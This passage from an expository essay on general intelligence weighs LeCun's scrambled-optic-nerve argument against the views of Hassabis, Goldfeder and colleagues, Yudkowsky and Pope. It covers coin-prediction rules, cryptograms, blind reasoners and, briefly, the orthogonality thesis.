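The count also doesn't explain why LeCun's patient would see badly. Specifying a permutation of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, roughly six billionths of the brain's capacity according to the count. The patient's brain would have plenty of room for that information, but it might lack connections between the places where related signals arrive. Whether the optic-nerve case holds therefore doesn't depend on the count.

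Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the point about the vast number of possible functions, but they apply a different standard to machines. They propose that AI research should aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to surpass people at anything people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They specified useful tasks to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless ones. Nearly all Boolean functions of a million bits are useless because their answers follow no pattern. If a machine doesn't need to learn them, it is unclear why it should matter that people can't.

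Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that they don't call their ideal machine general either. They insist that the word "general" matters, because researchers who think of people as general may set out merely to imitate them. This is a reasonable worry about research goals, but it doesn't make the count a better way to compare learners.

### Universal computation and finite resources

Hassabis mainly objects that LeCun is "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder quotes him. Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter measure it, covers all computable environments. Hassabis agrees that any finite system must specialise to some extent, and cites the no-free-lunch theorems. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He describes both brains and AI foundation models (large networks trained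 on broad collections of data) as approximate Turing machines.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the rules.

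In this sense, scrambling the optic nerve would put nothing permanently beyond the patient's reach. Finding the permutation from the correlations between pixels and undoing it are both easy computations, but they would be very slow by hand. Even if the patient already knew the permutation and could write one value per second in its proper place, restoring a 28×28 digit would take 13 minutes, and restoring a single view through a million fibres would take eleven and a half days without a break.

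Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited.

Universality is also too easy to achieve to define general intelligence. An ordinary desktop computer with unlimited memory would be universal, but it learns nothing until someone installs a learning program. Running a program is much easier than finding the right one. Neither LeCun's count nor Hassabis's criterion is much use for comparing learners, because the first excludes every possible machine and the second admits almost any programmable one.

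Hassabis has a better argument from human achievements. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. They did so with limited time and memory, so pointing to those limits does not answer him. However, these achievements also took many people, often over centuries, with the help of writing and instruments, so they are more direct evidence of what a civilisation can learn than of what a single brain can.

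Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a learner divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks have a common structure. A person who learns to read, for example, can use that skill in both chemistry and law. Finite resources rule out competence at everything, but how broad a learner can be depends on how much its tasks have in common.

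### Generality as a matter of degree

Hassabis and LeCun agree that finite learners have to specialise to some extent, which leaves the question of how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, addressed this question eight years earlier in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had argued that general intelligence does not exist, since a human mind is specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky accepts that people are not absolutely general, but argues that some learners cope with a much wider range of environments than others.

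Yudkowsky illustrates this with rules for predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with heads and tails equally likely and adjusts the probability after each flip. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). A person can do better still by noticing a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The most general rule on his list, Solomonoff induction, includes every computable pattern and gives more weight to simpler ones, but no real computer could run it.

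The table shows the long-run average penalty per flip, where lower is better. The penalty for each flip is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the rule's probability for the actual result.

| Rule | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Laplace's rule, plus a search for repeating patterns | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0 | 1.00 |

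Calling all three rules "specialised" would hide a large difference between them, even though none can predict every sequence and nothing can beat 1.00 on a fair coin. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of people and octopuses. Unlike octopuses, people can function on the Moon, because learning from past experience still works there.

Which of two learners does better can depend on the inputs. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 beat the single-pixel transformer on ordinary photographs and lost to it on scrambled ones. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence in general is similar. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and see no non-arbitrary way to combine those goals and environments into one scale. They also stress that few environments suit people, since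 most human plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, since he claims only a rough order among learners far apart. On either view, doing badly on a permuted objective makes a learner somewhat less general, but not simply "specialised". Yudkowsky would probably consider the difference small, because he cares about the environments the real world is likely to produce, which don't include a randomly rewired optic nerve.

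Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, attributes generality to the learning process, not to the abilities it produces. Yudkowsky had remarked that fully general people would be as good at programming as they are at running. Pope replied that evolution gave people a general way of learning, then biased it towards what they needed to survive. He compares it to the transformer, which engineers designed for language but which also learned to recognise images, process audio and navigate games with almost no modification.

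In the scrambling experiments, most of a vision transformer's dependence on the pixel layout comes from cutting the picture into patches, a small modification. One choice about how a general learning process receives its input can evidently make it quite specialised.

Whether experience can overcome a bias depends on the kind of bias. MIRI's reply suggests that a part of the brain might resemble a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, or Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 0.73 initially but changes with further flips. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, the second estimate falls to about 0.13 after 1,000 more flips and 0.08 after 10,000.

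Pope's account suggests a bias that can change with experience, while LeCun's suggests a fixed one. The biological evidence partly supports both. Ferrets' auditory cortex learned to organise visual signals, but activity seems able to adjust connections in the visual cortex over only a few millimetres.

### From vision to reasoning

Even if the visual cortex could never adapt to LeCun's device, the patient might still be able to reason about the scrambled signals. Yudkowsky makes the same point about movement, in response to Chollet's question of whether a human brain placed in an octopus's body would ever learn to use its limbs. He allows that the part of the brain that controls movement might be too specialised, but he expects that people at a console could learn to operate an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars. They could also train a machine-learning program to control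 it. LeCun's patient could likewise use a program that recovers the pixel layout.

Newspaper cryptograms illustrate the difference between perceiving and reasoning. The setter consistently replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4×10²⁶ ways to do this, and hardly anyone can read the result at a glance, but many people can solve it with a pencil by looking for common letters and short words. A test of reading speed alone would badly underestimate what they can work out. Cryptograms are easier than scrambled photographs, though, because the letters stay in order and the solver knows that the message is in English.

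At worst, LeCun's patient would be blind, and blindness does not prevent a person from reasoning well. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about age one and became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. LeCun's example of the gas also weakens his argument, because physicists worked out that heat consists of the motion of molecules even though nobody can see them move.

LeCun's case is more persuasive as an illustration than as a proof. If one large part of the brain relies on an assumption that its owner never notices, other parts may do so too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out weaknesses in human reasoning, including small working memory, slow arithmetic and difficulty with abstract logic. But establishing these weaknesses requires evidence beyond the scrambled-pixel test, and a small working memory, like slow search in chess, may reflect limited resources rather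 than specialisation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that seeing and solving verbal puzzles are a single ability, which makes it risky to infer anything about one from the other. But they point out that a concept of intelligence without vision would exclude a large part of human cognition. A person who could never learn to see through a permutation would have a real limitation, even if it did not affect their reasoning.

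An experiment on reasoning would have to alter something that reasoning depends on. For example, researchers could rewrite a logic puzzle about families or money with unfamiliar content but the same logical structure. If people did much worse on the new version even after long practice, that would be evidence that their reasoning is specialised too. Dubey and colleagues took a similar approach with disguised video games, but the games mainly tested expectations about what objects look like, and each person played only once.

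### Recognition and goals

Permuting the pixels changes what a learner has to recognise but not the goal of its training, which rewards correct labels in every version. The results are therefore at most indirect evidence about the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a system that has learned to recognise ships, whatever the pixel order, could use that skill to rescue them or to sink them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, which leaves out goals that are too complex for the agent to use and goals that refer to its own intelligence. LeCun also treats intelligence and the desire to dominate as separate. To test these ideas, an experimenter would have to change an agent's goal while keeping its abilities the same. Scrambling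 does show that a learner can be highly capable with one kind of input and much less so with another, which could make it bad at pursuing a goal that depends on unfamiliar inputs.
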